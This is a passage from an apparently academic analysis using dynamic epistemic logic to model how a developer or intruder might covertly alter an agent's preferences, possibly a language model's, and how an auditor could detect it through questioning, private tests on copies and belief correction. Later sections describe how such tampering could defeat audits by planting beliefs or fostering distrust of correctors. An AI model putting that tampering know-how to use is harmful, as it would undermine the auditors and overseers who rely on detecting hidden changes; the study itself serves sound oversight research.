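
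Van Benthem and Liu propose protecting introspection by removing similar links at all the worlds the agent cannot tell apart, but this does not help the sleeper. Once the suggestion has removed the link from the waking world to the sleeping one, ⟨pref⟩asleep is false at the waking world. To make it false at the sleeping world too, we would have to remove that world's link to itself, but a preference order must link every world to itself. They also propose studying which suggestions always preserve introspection and regarding only those as sensible. By that standard, a suggestion to prefer being awake would not be sensible when the agent cannot tell whether they are awake.

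### Why asking the agent may not help

Suppose that A cannot tell *change* from *nothing*, and that D or U asks it in the morning whether anything has changed. There is a short argument that the answer will be useless:

1. A's knowledge relation is an equivalence relation, and it links the world where the change occurred to the world where nothing happened.
2. A therefore knows the same things at both worlds.
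3. A's sincere reports depend only on what it knows.
4. So A makes the same reports whether or not the change occurred.

Point 1 logically implies point 2. Call the two worlds s and t, and suppose that A knows φ at s. Take any world u that A cannot distinguish from t. Since s ∼ t and t ∼ u, transitivity gives s ∼ u, so φ is true at u. This holds for every such u, so A knows φ at t. By symmetry, A also knows at s whatever it knows at t.

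If the conclusion is right, questioning A should not change U's confidence that D altered A. If U put the probability at 30 per cent before hearing A's answers, it should still be 30 per cent afterwards, because A would have given the same answers either way. This holds however many questions U asks and however cleverly U phrases them.

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proves a theorem about actions in general that has the same core. In his models, each agent has a local state at each moment, containing the information it may use to decide what to do. An agent cannot tell two situations apart if its local state is the same in both. Moses calls an action conscious if the agent's local state determines whether it performs the action. His theorem states that if ψ is a necessary condition for a conscious action, then *knowing* ψ is also necessary. To see why, suppose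 that an agent performs the action without knowing ψ. Then ψ is false in some situation that the agent cannot tell from the actual one. Its local state is the same there, so it performs the action there too, which means ψ is not necessary.

One of his examples is a cash machine that must pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it must refuse her. Otherwise it would also pay customers without enough money whenever the connection was down.

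The same holds for an agent that may report a change in its preferences only if one has occurred. After a change that it cannot detect, it has to keep silent, though the report would be true. If A must instead report every change, it may keep silent only if nothing has changed and so, by the theorem, only if it *knows* that nothing has changed. If D might alter A on any night without A noticing, A has to report a change every morning. No reporting rule can then avoid both false alarms and missed changes.

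The argument assumes that knowledge is an equivalence relation, which can fail when preferences change by small degrees. Suppose that the strength of A's preference for a lies on a scale from 0 to 100, and that A cannot distinguish strengths that differ by a single point. Indistinguishability is then not transitive, since A can distinguish 50 from 52 but cannot distinguish either from 51. A knows that the strength is at most 51 when it is 50, but not when it is 51, because it cannot rule out 52. So A knows slightly different things at two worlds that it cannot tell apart, and an accurate report of what it knows could reveal a change that is too small for A to notice.

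Replacing knowledge with belief does not help. If A's arrows are transitive and Euclidean, as they usually are in models of belief, then A has the same beliefs at s and t whenever an arrow leads from s to t, even if none leads back.

The assumption about reports is more doubtful. Suppose U asks A "a or b?" instead of asking it to describe its preferences, and A names whichever appeals to it more. A's answer then comes from the preference itself rather than from A's knowledge of it, so the answer will change if the preference does. Whether this is possible depends on whether A can act on a preference it does not know it has.

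### Acting on an unknown preference

Moses's theorem seems to rule this out. If A's local state determines its answer, and the answer after *change* differs from the answer after *nothing*, then A's local state must differ too. By his definition, A can then tell the two worlds apart, which contradicts our assumption. So A must know any preference that affects its conscious actions.

Game theory makes a similar assumption. Liu describes a game in which one player does not see the other's opening move, which can be of two kinds, and a different reply wins against each kind. The player knows that she has a winning reply but not which one it is, so she cannot just decide to play it. A strategy is called uniform if it chooses the same move in all positions that the player cannot tell apart. Liu cites a result of van Benthem's that, in finite games, uniform strategies are exactly those that can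 be defined using conditions the player knows to be true or false. If A follows a uniform strategy and does not know which option it ranks higher, it cannot follow the rule "take the option you rank higher", and it must choose the same option whether or not D altered it.

But Moses uses "know" in a very weak sense. He ascribes knowledge from outside, and the agent need not compute or represent anything. In one of his examples, a lamp switch in the off position "knows" that the lamp is not lit. Liu warns against reading too much into such descriptions. A simple program that repeats its opponent's last move may "know" that it is in a cooperative state, even if nothing inside it represents this fact. So we can conclude only that a preference that steers A's choices must be somewhere in A, not that A can report it.

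We can represent this by splitting A into two parts, one that chooses between options and one that answers questions about A. The choosing part can tell *change* from *nothing*, at least in Moses's sense, because its ranking is different. The answering part cannot, if it has access to A's memories but not to the ranking. The argument about reports then applies to the answering part alone: A gives the same account of itself whether or not D altered it, but it chooses differently. A single relation ∼_A cannot describe such an agent. (The answering part may be able to learn from the choices that A makes, which is one way to correct a false belief about one's own preferences.)

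How plausible this division is depends on what a preference is. On the dispositional view, to prefer a to b is to be disposed to choose a over b. The strictest version is revealed preference theory, long popular with economists, on which A strictly prefers a to b if and only if it never chooses b over a when both are available. An agent can have a disposition without knowing about it. People have accents and ways of walking that they could not describe, and D could presumably alter these without their noticing. A hidden change is therefore easy to understand on this view, since A has merely become disposed to choose b. But a state that never influenced any choice would not count as a preference.

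On the mental-state view, a preference is a state of the agent that compares two alternatives and helps *cause* its choices. Preferences can therefore explain behaviour. Someone who says she took the train because she prefers trains is giving a reason, whereas on the strictest dispositional view she would only be restating her habit. The mental-state view also allows an agent to have preferences about matters it cannot decide, such as which of two strangers wins a prize.

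The view that preferences are mental states leaves open whether agents know their own preferences, and its defenders differ on this. Daniel Hausman takes preferences to be judgements that one alternative is better than another, all things considered. It is hard to see how A could make this judgement in favour of b and be unable to say so when asked. If Hausman is right, A could normally tell *change* from *nothing*, and the argument about reports would fail at the outset. Other philosophers tie preferences more closely to choice. If a preference is whatever state produces A's choices, A may have no better access to it than to the states that control its balance.

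The dispositional view and this last version of the mental-state view both allow a preference to affect an agent's choices without the agent knowing. The judgement view largely rules this out. But even on the judgement view, something in an agent could change what it chooses without changing what it judges, and for D and U the change in choices may matter more than what we call it. We can learn how much access real agents have to the causes of their choices from experiments on people and language models, but not from logic.

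### Perfect recall

So far we have mostly allowed A to remember what it used to prefer. Product update guarantees this if A knew its preference at the time, because agents never lose the ability to tell two old worlds apart. Liu calls the rule's condition on the old worlds the memory component, and its condition on the events the observation component.

With the atom h we can prove that the memory survives. Suppose that A knew yesterday that it preferred a, so K_A g was true, and let e be *put-a*, *put-b* or *nothing*. The axiom for events and knowledge, which Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi include in their system, reduces [E, e]K_A h to a conjunction of formulas K_A[E, f]h, one for each event f that A cannot tell from e. Each of these events gives h the old value of g, so [E, f]h is equivalent to g if f can occur anywhere. Every part of the conjunction is therefore equivalent to K_A g, which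 was true. So A knows this morning that it preferred a yesterday, whatever D did and however little of it A observed. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi also have an axiom that combines any two successive events into one, so D cannot erase the memory by altering A in several stages if every event leaves the facts about the past unchanged.

*Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators* (2010) distinguishes two ideas behind perfect recall. In the first, agents remember all their earlier states of knowledge, so they can rule out any history in which they would have known different things along the way. In the second, every history that an agent considers possible after an event continues one that it considered possible before. Product update satisfies a strict form of this second condition, in which the later history adds exactly one event to the earlier one, so the agent also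 keeps count of the events.

Liu proves a converse. Repeatedly applying the same event model to some starting model can produce a given tree of possible histories if and only if the tree satisfies three conditions. First, agents have perfect recall in the strict form. Second, if an agent ever fails to distinguish two events, those events never help it distinguish two situations that it could not already distinguish. Third, whether an event can occur depends only on the facts and on what the agents know, including what they know about each other. Perfect recall is therefore built into the definition of product update, so modeling a forgetful agent requires changing the definition or adding to it.

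Perfect recall also makes advance warnings effective. If D tells A that tonight's procedure will make A prefer b, and A observes the procedure, then A knows in the morning that it prefers b. In symbols, K_A[e]φ implies [e]K_A φ for any event e that A can tell from all others. Liu points out that this fails for most of us. For example, she may know that drinking will make her boring, but after drinking she may not know that she is boring. A procedure that damages memory can make a warning useless in the same way.

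### Erasing the old preference

To make A prefer b and forget that it ever preferred a, D needs an event that *adds* uncertainty. Van Eijck's amnesia events are an obvious place to look. Besides the two mentioned earlier, in which an agent forgets everything, van Eijck describes a selective kind in which an agent forgets everything about a single statement p. It consists of one event that everybody observes, with the substitution

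{A ↦ (R_A ∪ (∼_A; ?¬p))*}.

Here R_A links a world to any world that A finds at least as plausible. The program adds a link from every world to every not-p world that A cannot distinguish from it. Let p be h, "A preferred a yesterday", and suppose that A believes h but does not know it. Before the event, the h-world was more plausible to A than the not-h-world, so the only link between them ran from the not-h-world to the h-world. The program adds a link in the opposite direction, which makes the two worlds equally plausible, and A no longer believes that it preferred a.

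However, this works only for beliefs that fall short of knowledge. Van Eijck applies each substitution separately within each group of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. If A *knows* h, its group contains no not-h-world for a link to lead to, and the event has no effect. Because of this restriction, van Eijck's global amnesia does not remove A's knowledge either. In his guru example, Jan does lose knowledge when he takes over Sonja's beliefs, but this requires lifting the restriction. The program is also one-sided. If A believed that it had *not* preferred a, the not-h-world would already be more plausible and would remain so, and A would forget nothing.

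Other logics treat forgetting as a loss of knowledge. According to *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014), Baral and Zhang define forgetting φ as an update after which the agent knows neither φ nor its negation, and van Ditmarsch, Herzig, Lang and Marquis use an operator [Fg(p)] to describe what is true after the agent forgets what it knew about p. D needs this kind of forgetting. If A has been altered and knows it, the only world A considers possible is (a, put-b). To make A forget both its old preference and the alteration, we must add (b, nothing) to the worlds it considers possible. A then knows that it prefers b, but doesn't know that it ever preferred anything else.

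If we delete the memory component from product update, A's uncertainty after an event depends only on which event it has just observed, but A can still retain knowledge from earlier events. Liu calls such agents forgetful updaters and at first took them to be the same as agents who remember only the last event, but Josh Snyder found a counterexample. An agent who does not know whether p learns p from an event that can occur only if p is true. A second event then occurs that would also have been possible at the start if p had been false. An agent who remembered only this second event would be unsure about p again, but the forgetful updater still knows p because the update has deleted every world where p is false. Snyder's solution is to keep all the worlds in the model, including those where an event could not have occurred. This is not enough for A if everybody knew from the start that it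 preferred a, because the model never contained a world where A preferred b and we have to create one.

Without the memory component, A may also forget too much. Suppose A observes *put-b* one night and *nothing* the next. A learns nothing about its ranking from the last event, so it may no longer know its current preferences or its earlier ones. To let A forget the past but still know its current preferences, we can link two worlds for A when the last events look the same to it and it has the same ranking at both.

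Event models with postconditions offer another way to model forgetting. Suppose that, after the alteration, one event would leave h as it is and another would reverse it, and that A cannot tell them apart. If the first occurs, h is still true, but A no longer knows that it is. This gives the right result for h without changing product update. Taken literally, though, it describes an agent who is unsure whether something has just altered its past and who can still remember having known what it preferred, which is not what we ordinarily mean by forgetting.

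Whichever method we use, D cannot erase only A's knowledge of its old preference, because A is logically omniscient. Suppose A remembers that every day last week it asked for a, and knows that it would not have done so unless it preferred a. Then A knows that it preferred a, and any event that removes this knowledge must also remove its memory of the requests or its knowledge that it would not have made them without that preference.

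## False beliefs about one's own preferences, and how they are corrected

An agent that cannot tell *change* from *nothing* no longer knows what it prefers, but it need not have any false beliefs. People are often more confident than such an agent. Someone who has preferred coffee to tea for years will say they prefer coffee without considering that their taste may have changed overnight. If it has, their belief about their own preference is false.

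### Sure that nothing happened

Suppose again that there is a single world w, where g is true, and that D applies *change*, which makes g false. This time A takes for granted that nothing happened. We therefore give A the arrows U had when U took the same thing for granted, both of which lead to *nothing*. Product update gives two worlds, (w, change) and (w, nothing), and A's only arrow from each leads to (w, nothing).

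At the actual world, (w, change), g is false. But B_A g is true there, because g is true at (w, nothing). A also believes that it believes g, since its arrow from (w, nothing) leads back to (w, nothing). So A believes g ∧ B_A g, that is, that it prefers a and correctly believes that it does.

A's arrows are transitive and Euclidean, which makes A right about what it believes but not necessarily about what it prefers. A can still be wrong about its preferences when each world has its own preference order. At the world where D put b on top, A's arrow leads to a world where its ranking has a on top, so A falsely believes that it prefers a.

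### A choice that A thought impossible

In the morning somebody offers A both options, and A takes b. This can happen only if A's choices come from its preference and not from its beliefs about its preference, as they did when we split A into a choosing part and an answering part. The arrows describe the answering part, which finds out what A has chosen the same way U does.

Assume for now that A chooses b only if g is false, so the event *choose-b* has the precondition ¬g. Assume also that everyone observes this event. Product update keeps (w, change) and deletes (w, nothing). But A's only arrow led to (w, nothing), so A now considers no world possible. It therefore believes everything, including both g and ¬g, as Bob did after Anne announced that she knew whether p.

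The axiom for events and belief shows when this happens:

1. [choose-b]B_A ⊥
2. ↔ (¬g → B_A[choose-b]⊥), by the axiom
3. ↔ (¬g → B_A g), because [choose-b]⊥ is true exactly where A cannot choose b, which is where g is true

When g is false, A's beliefs collapse if and only if A believed g. By the same calculation, U's beliefs collapse if U was sure that nothing happened. D's beliefs do not collapse, because D knew about the change.

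Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, point out that only the agent without arrows has inconsistent beliefs. The model stays consistent because it still has an actual world. According to van Benthem and Smets, van Benthem noticed around 2005 that models of belief with plain arrows have this defect. The arrows record what an agent believes, but not what it would believe if it turned out to be wrong.

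### Ranking the possibilities in advance

We can supply the missing information with a plausibility order. We go back to linking *change* and *nothing*, so that A cannot tell them apart, and add that A finds *nothing* more plausible. As before, A believes what is true at the most plausible of the worlds it cannot rule out.

We also need a rule for ordering the worlds after an event. Van Benthem and Smets use one that comes from Baltag and Smets and is known as action-priority update. Write x ≤ᵢ y for "i finds y at least as plausible as x", and x <ᵢ y if i finds y strictly more plausible. Then, among pairs that i cannot tell apart,

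- (w, e) ≤ᵢ (v, f) if and only if e <ᵢ f, or both e ≤ᵢ f and w ≤ᵢ v.

Like van Eijck's rule, this one compares events first and uses the old order only to break ties.

For A the calculation is short:

1. After the night, (w, nothing) is more plausible to A than (w, change), because *nothing* is more plausible than *change*. A believes g, which is false.
2. *Choose-b* deletes (w, nothing), because g is true there.
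3. The only world left is (w, change), so it is now the most plausible. A believes ¬g, and also believes that D altered it.

A was already disposed to reach this conclusion. Let B_A^ψ φ mean that φ is true at the most plausible ψ worlds that A cannot rule out. This is called conditional belief. Van Benthem and Smets give an axiom for belief after a public announcement, and it applies equally to a choice that everyone observes. If the atom d stands for "D altered A", it gives us

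[choose-b]B_A d ↔ (¬g → B_A^¬g d).

So A blames D after the choice if and only if it already believed that if it turned out not to prefer a, then D must have altered it.

True information can also mislead, because a plausibility order determines all such reactions in advance. Suppose that A cannot tell apart *nothing*, *put-b* and *put-a*, and ranks them in that order, most plausible first. A already prefers a when D performs *put-a*, so A correctly believes that it prefers a. Then D truthfully announces that it altered A during the night. This deletes the world where nothing happened, *put-b* becomes the most plausible explanation, and A wrongly concludes that it now prefers b. If A then finds itself choosing a, it will delete the *put-b* world and correctly believe again that it prefers a. In the terminology of van Benthem and Smets, A's original belief was true but not *safe*. A safe belief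 is true at every world at least as plausible as the actual one, so no true information about the facts can overturn it.

This remedy has a drawback. An agent in these models never entirely rules out the truth, so A is no longer sure that nothing happened and only finds it more plausible. This seems to describe most people fairly well, since they say they are certain of what they like but will reconsider if they keep choosing something else. It does not describe an agent that has never considered that it might be altered.

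### Revising beliefs without a ranking

Such an agent would need an update that keeps beliefs consistent without using a plausibility order. Schlögl and colleagues designed their private updates partly for this purpose. Their procedure starts from a goal, such as B_A ¬g, and builds an event model that gives A this belief and changes as little else as possible. In one of their examples, Loki tricks Balder into believing that Loki and Thor have both settled on an answer to an exam question, although the three have a common belief that nobody knows the answer. Publicly announcing that Loki and Thor had settled on an answer would make everyone's beliefs inconsistent. The private update changes only what Balder believes about the other two, and everyone's beliefs stay consistent.

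However, it does not keep A's beliefs consistent. Suppose that A privately finds a record of its choice, and we apply the procedure to the goal B_A ¬g. A's arrow then has to lead to a world where g is false, but A considers no such world possible. Schlögl and colleagues prove that giving an agent a new belief about the facts makes its beliefs inconsistent if and only if the agent had already ruled that belief out. Their method would stop A's inconsistency from spreading to D and U, but A would still believe everything.

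Thielscher and Son solve this problem. They start from the AGM postulates, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, which set standards for rational belief revision. Among other things, the agent should accept the new claim, and its beliefs should be consistent unless the claim contradicts itself. These standards are fairly easy to meet. One operation that satisfies Thielscher and Son's versions of them responds to a contradicted belief by starting again from a model in which nobody believes anything about the facts except tautologies. With this operation, a single unexpected choice would make A, D and U forget everything else they believed about the world.

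A more careful operation takes each world A considers possible and changes as few facts in it as needed to make the new belief true. A considered only (w, nothing) possible, so the operation makes a copy of this world in which g is false and redirects A's arrow to the copy. A now believes ¬g and has consistent beliefs. D and U keep their beliefs about the facts.

Only g has changed in the copy, so A still believes that D did nothing. A has accepted that it doesn't prefer a but has no explanation for this. Thielscher and Son allow simple rules connecting one fact to another, so we can supply an explanation by adding a rule that ¬g requires d. The revision then has to make d true as well.

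A's beliefs about itself are also odd. In Thielscher and Son's event model, A's arrow from the altered copy leads to an unaltered one, where g is true. So A believes that it does not prefer a, but also believes that it *believes* it does. Their postulates permit this because they cover only beliefs about facts. The oddity matters more here than it would for a belief about the weather, because A is trying to correct its beliefs about itself. Pointing the arrow from the altered copy back to that same copy removes the oddity without changing A's beliefs about the facts.

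If A can conceive of having been altered, the plausibility order seems the better model, because A then learns what happened as well as what it prefers. Minimal revision suits an agent that had not considered this possibility.

### What a surprising choice proves

Both remedies assume that a choice of b establishes ¬g, because we gave *choose-b* that precondition. But in *Rational Causes*, a thesis on the concept of preference in the social sciences, Grüne gives several other explanations for behaviour that contradicts the preferences we have ascribed to somebody. They may have made a mistake, or something like a drug or exhaustion may have interfered. We may have misdescribed the options they faced, or the theory we used to ascribe preferences may be wrong. Grüne infers a change in preference only if none of these explanations fits and we can identify a possible cause of the change. Such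 a cause is weak evidence by itself. For example, we cannot infer that somebody now prefers a low-carbohydrate diet just because they have passed many billboards advertising one.

Grüne suggests checking whether behaviour was a mistake by telling people that they acted against their preferences. If they agree, this confirms that they made a mistake. The test fails for a hidden change because A still believes that it prefers a. If U points out that A took b, A will sincerely agree that it made a mistake. Grüne elsewhere calls introspection unreliable and infers preferences from behaviour alone, which is a good reason not to give A's answer much weight.

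Repeating the choice is a better test. Suppose that D alters A on one night in a hundred, and that an agent has an independent one-in-twenty chance, at each choice, of taking the option it does not prefer. One choice of b then raises the probability that A was altered from 1 per cent to about 16 per cent, and a second raises it to about 78 per cent.

Action-priority update cannot reproduce this gradual shift. Suppose A cannot tell whether its choice of b was *deliberate*, which is possible only if g is false, or a *slip*, which is possible only if g is true. If A finds a deliberate choice more plausible, it gives up g the first time it takes b, however unlikely it thought an alteration was. If it finds the two equally plausible, it falls back on its earlier plausibility order and goes on believing g however often it takes b. A plausibility order doesn't record how much more likely one explanation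 is than another, so A cannot use it to weigh a rare alteration against a less rare slip.

Even a deliberate and repeated choice of b may have another explanation. In *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, Lang and van der Torre distinguish three ways in which preferences seem to change. One person wants to eat the sushi on a plate until they learn that the fish is old. Another wants to go for a walk until it starts to rain. A third grows tired of their favourite mustard and starts to prefer another brand. The person's tastes have changed only in the last case. The sushi eater still ranks fresh sushi first, no sushi second and old sushi last, but now expects to get old sushi if they eat. Lang and van der Torre think that events often affect our preferences indirectly, by changing our beliefs first.

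To include this possibility, we have to separate how A ranks outcomes from how it chooses between options. Let s mean that a is spoiled, and from here on let g mean that A ranks an unspoiled a above b. A ranks b above a spoiled a, and it chooses by comparing the most plausible outcome of each option. One of three events occurred overnight. *Report* convinces A that a is spoiled but does not change its ranking.

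| Event | Is g true? | Does A believe s? | A chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nothing* | yes | no | a |
| *change* | no | no | b |
| *report* | yes | yes | b |

The precondition of *choose-b* is now ¬g ∨ B_A s. Agent U cannot tell the events *nothing*, *report* and *change* apart, but after seeing A take b, U can rule out the event *nothing*, though not *report* or *change*. If U finds *report* more plausible than *change*, U will believe that A's ranking is the same as before, and will be wrong if D reversed it.

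A is in a better position. As in van Eijck's system, agents in these plausibility models know what they believe, so A cannot confuse *report* with the other two events, even though it cannot tell *change* from *nothing*. If D reversed its ranking, A knows that it does not believe a is spoiled. When it takes b, only *change* remains. In general, agent i knows ¬g after the choice exactly if i knew beforehand that

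(¬g ∨ B_A s) → ¬g.

A knew this, because it knew that B_A s was false. U did not, because the formula is false at the *report* world.

U can therefore learn something by asking A about its beliefs. A hidden change leaves what A knows untouched, so there may be no point in asking A which option it prefers. But if U asks whether a is spoiled and A sincerely says no, U can rule out *report*. (We are assuming that A neither lies nor chooses b in order to mislead.)

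Another test uses A's choices rather than its answers. Suppose A originally ranked a above a third option c, and c above b. If D moved b to the top, A will now choose b over c, whereas if A merely believes that a is spoiled, it will still choose c over b. Grüne similarly expects a change in one preference to force changes in others, because the ranking has to remain consistent, and these further changes show up in later choices.

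U can also ask what A learned during the night. Lang and van der Torre prove that learning something one already believed doesn't change one's preferences, provided that it doesn't change the plausibility order. So if A learned only things it already believed, the belief explanation is much weaker. It is still possible, because some ways of revising beliefs reorder the less plausible worlds even when the agent already believed the news, and an option's most plausible outcome may be one of those worlds.

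### When beliefs have been altered too

A could use its own choice as evidence only because D had left A's beliefs about the options alone. Suppose that in another event, *both*, D reverses A's ranking and also convinces it that a is spoiled. A has the same beliefs after *both* as after *report* and chooses b in either case, so it cannot tell which event occurred. If A finds *report* more plausible, which is reasonable because food spoils more often than somebody tampers with our tastes, it goes on believing that it ranks an unspoiled a first. Choosing b does not surprise A, because it believes that a is spoiled. That belief is a real reason to choose b, but after *both* A would have chosen b without it.

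U can expose the change by correcting the planted belief. If U convinces A that a is not spoiled and offers the options again, A will return to a after *report* but take b again after *both*. B_A s is now false, so the precondition of *choose-b* is again just ¬g, and both A and U learn from a choice of b that the ranking has changed. The test depends on A accepting the correction, so it may fail if D has also led A to distrust anyone who says that a is not spoiled.

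D might instead interfere with what A knows about its own beliefs. The usual plausibility models exclude this, but van Benthem and Smets also describe models with a separate plausibility order at each world, just as world-relative preferences have a separate preference order at each world. In such a model, an agent can be unsure what it believes. The model could also describe van Eijck's patient, who forgets where her keys are and does not notice. If A does not know whether it believes that a is spoiled, it cannot distinguish *change* from *report*, and it learns no more from its own choice than U does.

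Offering b and c would still help in that case, since the result depends on A's ranking and beliefs, not on what A knows about itself. But D can defeat this test too, by convincing A that c is spoiled. If D can make A believe each option is as good or as bad as D likes, then A's old tastes combined with new beliefs could produce any ranking that its choices reveal. U would then have to correct those beliefs one by one, or obtain a record of what D did.

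## What developer, agent and auditor know about one another

Besides knowing about A's preference, each party may need to know what the others know. If D secretly altered A, D's next step may depend on whether A noticed, and U cannot judge A's answers without some idea of what A could observe.

Suppose everybody knows in the evening that A prefers a, so the initial model has a single world, where g is true. One of three events occurs overnight:

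- *noticed*: D makes A stop preferring a, and A notices.
- *unnoticed*: D makes the same alteration, and A does not notice.
- *unchanged*: D leaves A alone.

The first two events make g false. A can tell *noticed* from the other two events but cannot tell *unnoticed* from *unchanged*. D knows whether it altered A, but not whether A noticed. U cannot tell any of the events apart. Product update gives one world for each event, so we name each world after its event.

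| World | Is g true? | A cannot tell it from | D cannot tell it from | U cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *noticed* | no | no other world | *unnoticed* | the other two |
| *unnoticed* | no | *unchanged* | *noticed* | the other two |
| *unchanged* | yes | *unnoticed* | no other world | the other two |

Suppose D altered A and A noticed. A considers only the actual world possible, so K_A ¬g is true, and A knows that its preference has changed. D knows this about A's preference too, but does D know that A knows? The axiom for events and knowledge gives the answer:

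1. [noticed]K_D K_A ¬g
2. ↔ K_D[noticed]K_A ¬g ∧ K_D[unnoticed]K_A ¬g, because D cannot tell these two events apart
3. [unnoticed]K_A ¬g ↔ K_A[unnoticed]¬g ∧ K_A[unchanged]¬g, because A cannot tell these two apart
4. [unchanged]¬g ↔ ¬g, which was false in the evening

So the second half of line 2 is false, and D does not know that A knows. U considers the world *unchanged* possible, and g is true there, so U does not know that A's preference has changed. U lacks this knowledge at all three worlds, so A knows that U does not know. A also knows that D is unsure about A.

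A and D now both know about the change, which makes it *mutual* knowledge in the sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). It is not common knowledge, because D thinks A may have missed it. The encyclopedia's example of mutual knowledge is a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late but may think that no other student knows.

If D left A alone, D knows that A still prefers a and that A does not know this. A has lost this knowledge because D might have changed its preference without A noticing, and only D can restore that knowledge.

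### Asking A, then testing it

U can question A about the night or observe which option it chooses. As before, we assume that A answers truthfully and that its choice reveals its preference. The next table lists the worlds that each party cannot tell apart before any inquiry and after each one on its own.

| Inquiry | A | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *unnoticed*, *unchanged* | *noticed*, *unnoticed* | all three |
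| A tells everyone that it knows of no change | *unnoticed*, *unchanged* | none | *unnoticed*, *unchanged* |
| U tests A's choice in private | *unnoticed*, *unchanged* | *noticed*, *unnoticed* | *noticed*, *unnoticed* |
| U tests A's choice in public | none | *noticed*, *unnoticed* | *noticed*, *unnoticed* |

When A says that it knows of no change, it announces ¬K_A ¬g. This is false only at *noticed*, so the announcement deletes that world. U still cannot tell whether there was a change. But if D did alter A, U has helped D more than itself by questioning A in front of D, because D did not know whether A had noticed the change and now knows that it had not.

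The auditor can avoid this by questioning the agent out of the developer's hearing. The auditor then learns everything the agent knows about the night, while the developer remains unsure whether the agent noticed.

The model has no probabilities, so it slightly understates what U learns from a denial. Suppose U gives *noticed* a probability of 10 per cent, *unnoticed* 20 per cent and *unchanged* 70 per cent. A's denial lowers the probability of a change from 30 to about 22 per cent. If U instead thinks that A would notice nine changes in ten, the same denial lowers it to about 4 per cent. How much U learns from the denial therefore depends on how good A is at noticing changes, which the denial does not reveal.

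For the private test, U needs to observe a choice without A learning what it was. If A is a language model, U could test a copy. If A is a person, U could watch for a choice A makes absent-mindedly. A and D know that the test took place but not its result. De Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, call this kind of event a semi-private announcement. In their example, Ayla flips a coin and looks at it, while Blair sees only that Ayla knows the result.

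The test has two possible outcomes, *chose-a* with precondition g and *chose-b* with precondition ¬g. U can tell them apart but A and D cannot. Beforehand, U does not know which one will occur. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017) represents such an action by an event model with several designated events, one for each possible outcome. A formula [test]φ is then true if φ will be true after every outcome that can occur. At all three worlds,

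[test](K_U g ∨ K_U ¬g)

is true, so U knows in advance that the test will reveal A's preference. If A chooses a, U also learns that A does not know it still prefers a. If A chooses b, however, U cannot tell whether A is aware of the change, and is left knowing exactly what D knows.

U can find out which event occurred by combining the two inquiries. A's denial rules out *noticed*, and a private test then separates *unnoticed* from *unchanged*. If A chooses b, U knows that A's preference has changed without A knowing it. A learns nothing about its preference from either inquiry.

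Keeping the test itself secret requires a third event, *no test*, which A and D cannot distinguish from the other two. The model then has six worlds, and A no longer knows whether U knows what A prefers.

If everyone sees the test result, A learns its preference along with everyone else. Any uncertainty A had is gone, so U can no longer measure it. U still cannot tell *noticed* from *unnoticed*, and asking A whether it knows of a change no longer helps, because A will say yes in both cases. The facts and everything the parties know are the same at both worlds, so no formula in our language is true at one and false at the other.

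To express the difference, we need an atom for "A noticed the alteration when it happened". A knows whether this is true, because agents in these models have perfect recall. U can therefore ask A after the test whether it already knew beforehand, and will find out if A answers truthfully. If an agent's memory is less reliable, it is safer to ask before testing.

D can remove A's ignorance by describing it. Suppose D truthfully announces that A has changed and does not know it. The announcement is true only at *unnoticed*, so it deletes the other two worlds. A now knows that it has changed, so what D said is no longer true.

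### When somebody else altered the agent

Now suppose that if anyone altered A, it was an intruder T. T now has the links that D had, because T knows whether it altered A but not whether A noticed. D, like U, cannot tell any of the events apart.

If the agent, A, noticed the change, it knows something about itself that neither its developer, D, nor its auditor, U, knows. If A says that it knows of no change, D learns no more than U does, but T, if listening, may learn that the change went unnoticed. After a private test, U knows more about A than D does, so D has as much reason as U to want the result made public, even though a public test makes it harder to find out what A knew.

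This assumes that D considers an intrusion possible. If D is sure that nobody else can alter A, all of D's arrows lead to *unchanged*, and D falsely believes that A still prefers a. If A then announces that it noticed a change, D's beliefs become inconsistent unless we give D a plausibility order, as we did for A.

Even if D has never heard of T, D knows in this model that T knows whether A has changed, because T knows this at every world. Singh and Khemani (2020), in *Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning About Agents in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the problem to the usual definition of a model, which gives every agent arrows from every world and so makes it common knowledge who the agents are. By their definition, i is certain that j is an agent only if j has at least one arrow leaving every world that i considers possible. We could therefore let D's arrows lead to a copy of *unchanged* from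 which T has no arrows. But the clause for belief then makes T believe every statement at that copy, so we can't take the model literally on what D thinks T believes.

### Who knows what the others can observe

U knows that D knows whether A has changed, and this is common knowledge among all three, even though we never said that anyone told U how much D can observe. The common knowledge follows from the links in the event model, which are the same whatever the parties have been told about each other.

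Nalls and Bjorndahl (2017), in *Endogenizing Epistemic Actions*, argue that this is a general defect of event models. In their example, Anne and Bob do not know whether a company policy has passed. Carl announces the result in French, which Bob understands and Anne does not. The model has two events, one for each result, and only Bob can tell them apart. After the update, Bob knows the result, as he should, but Anne also knows that he knows it, although nothing in the example implies that she knows he speaks French.

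To make Anne unsure of this, we need a fact q, "Bob speaks French", and a third event in which Carl speaks and Bob does not understand. If Anne speaks French, she learns the result even when Bob does not, so we have to split the third event in two. If Bob is also unsure whether Anne speaks French, we need another fact and more events. Nalls and Bjorndahl object that Carl does the same thing whoever understands him, so the added facts are about the listeners and not about what he did.

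Their objection also applies to *noticed* and *unnoticed*, in which D does the same thing to A. The problem gets worse if D may have a log that records whether A noticed, and A does not know whether D has one. D can tell *noticed* from *unnoticed* only if there is a log, so we need two versions of each event, one with the log and one without. With *unchanged*, this makes five events and six worlds. If A noticed and there is a log, D knows that A knows, but A does not know whether D knows this.

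Instead of adding events, Nalls and Bjorndahl let an agent's ability to tell events apart vary from world to world. Each agent i has a function fᵢ that assigns to every world w a relation on the events. The rule for links becomes

- (w, e) ∼ᵢ (v, f) if and only if w ∼ᵢ v and fᵢ(w) links e to f.

With this rule, we can represent the log with the original three events. D's function separates *noticed* from *unnoticed* at worlds with a log and links them at worlds without one. An ordinary event model is the special case in which every fᵢ is constant, and this is the precise sense in which such a model is common knowledge.

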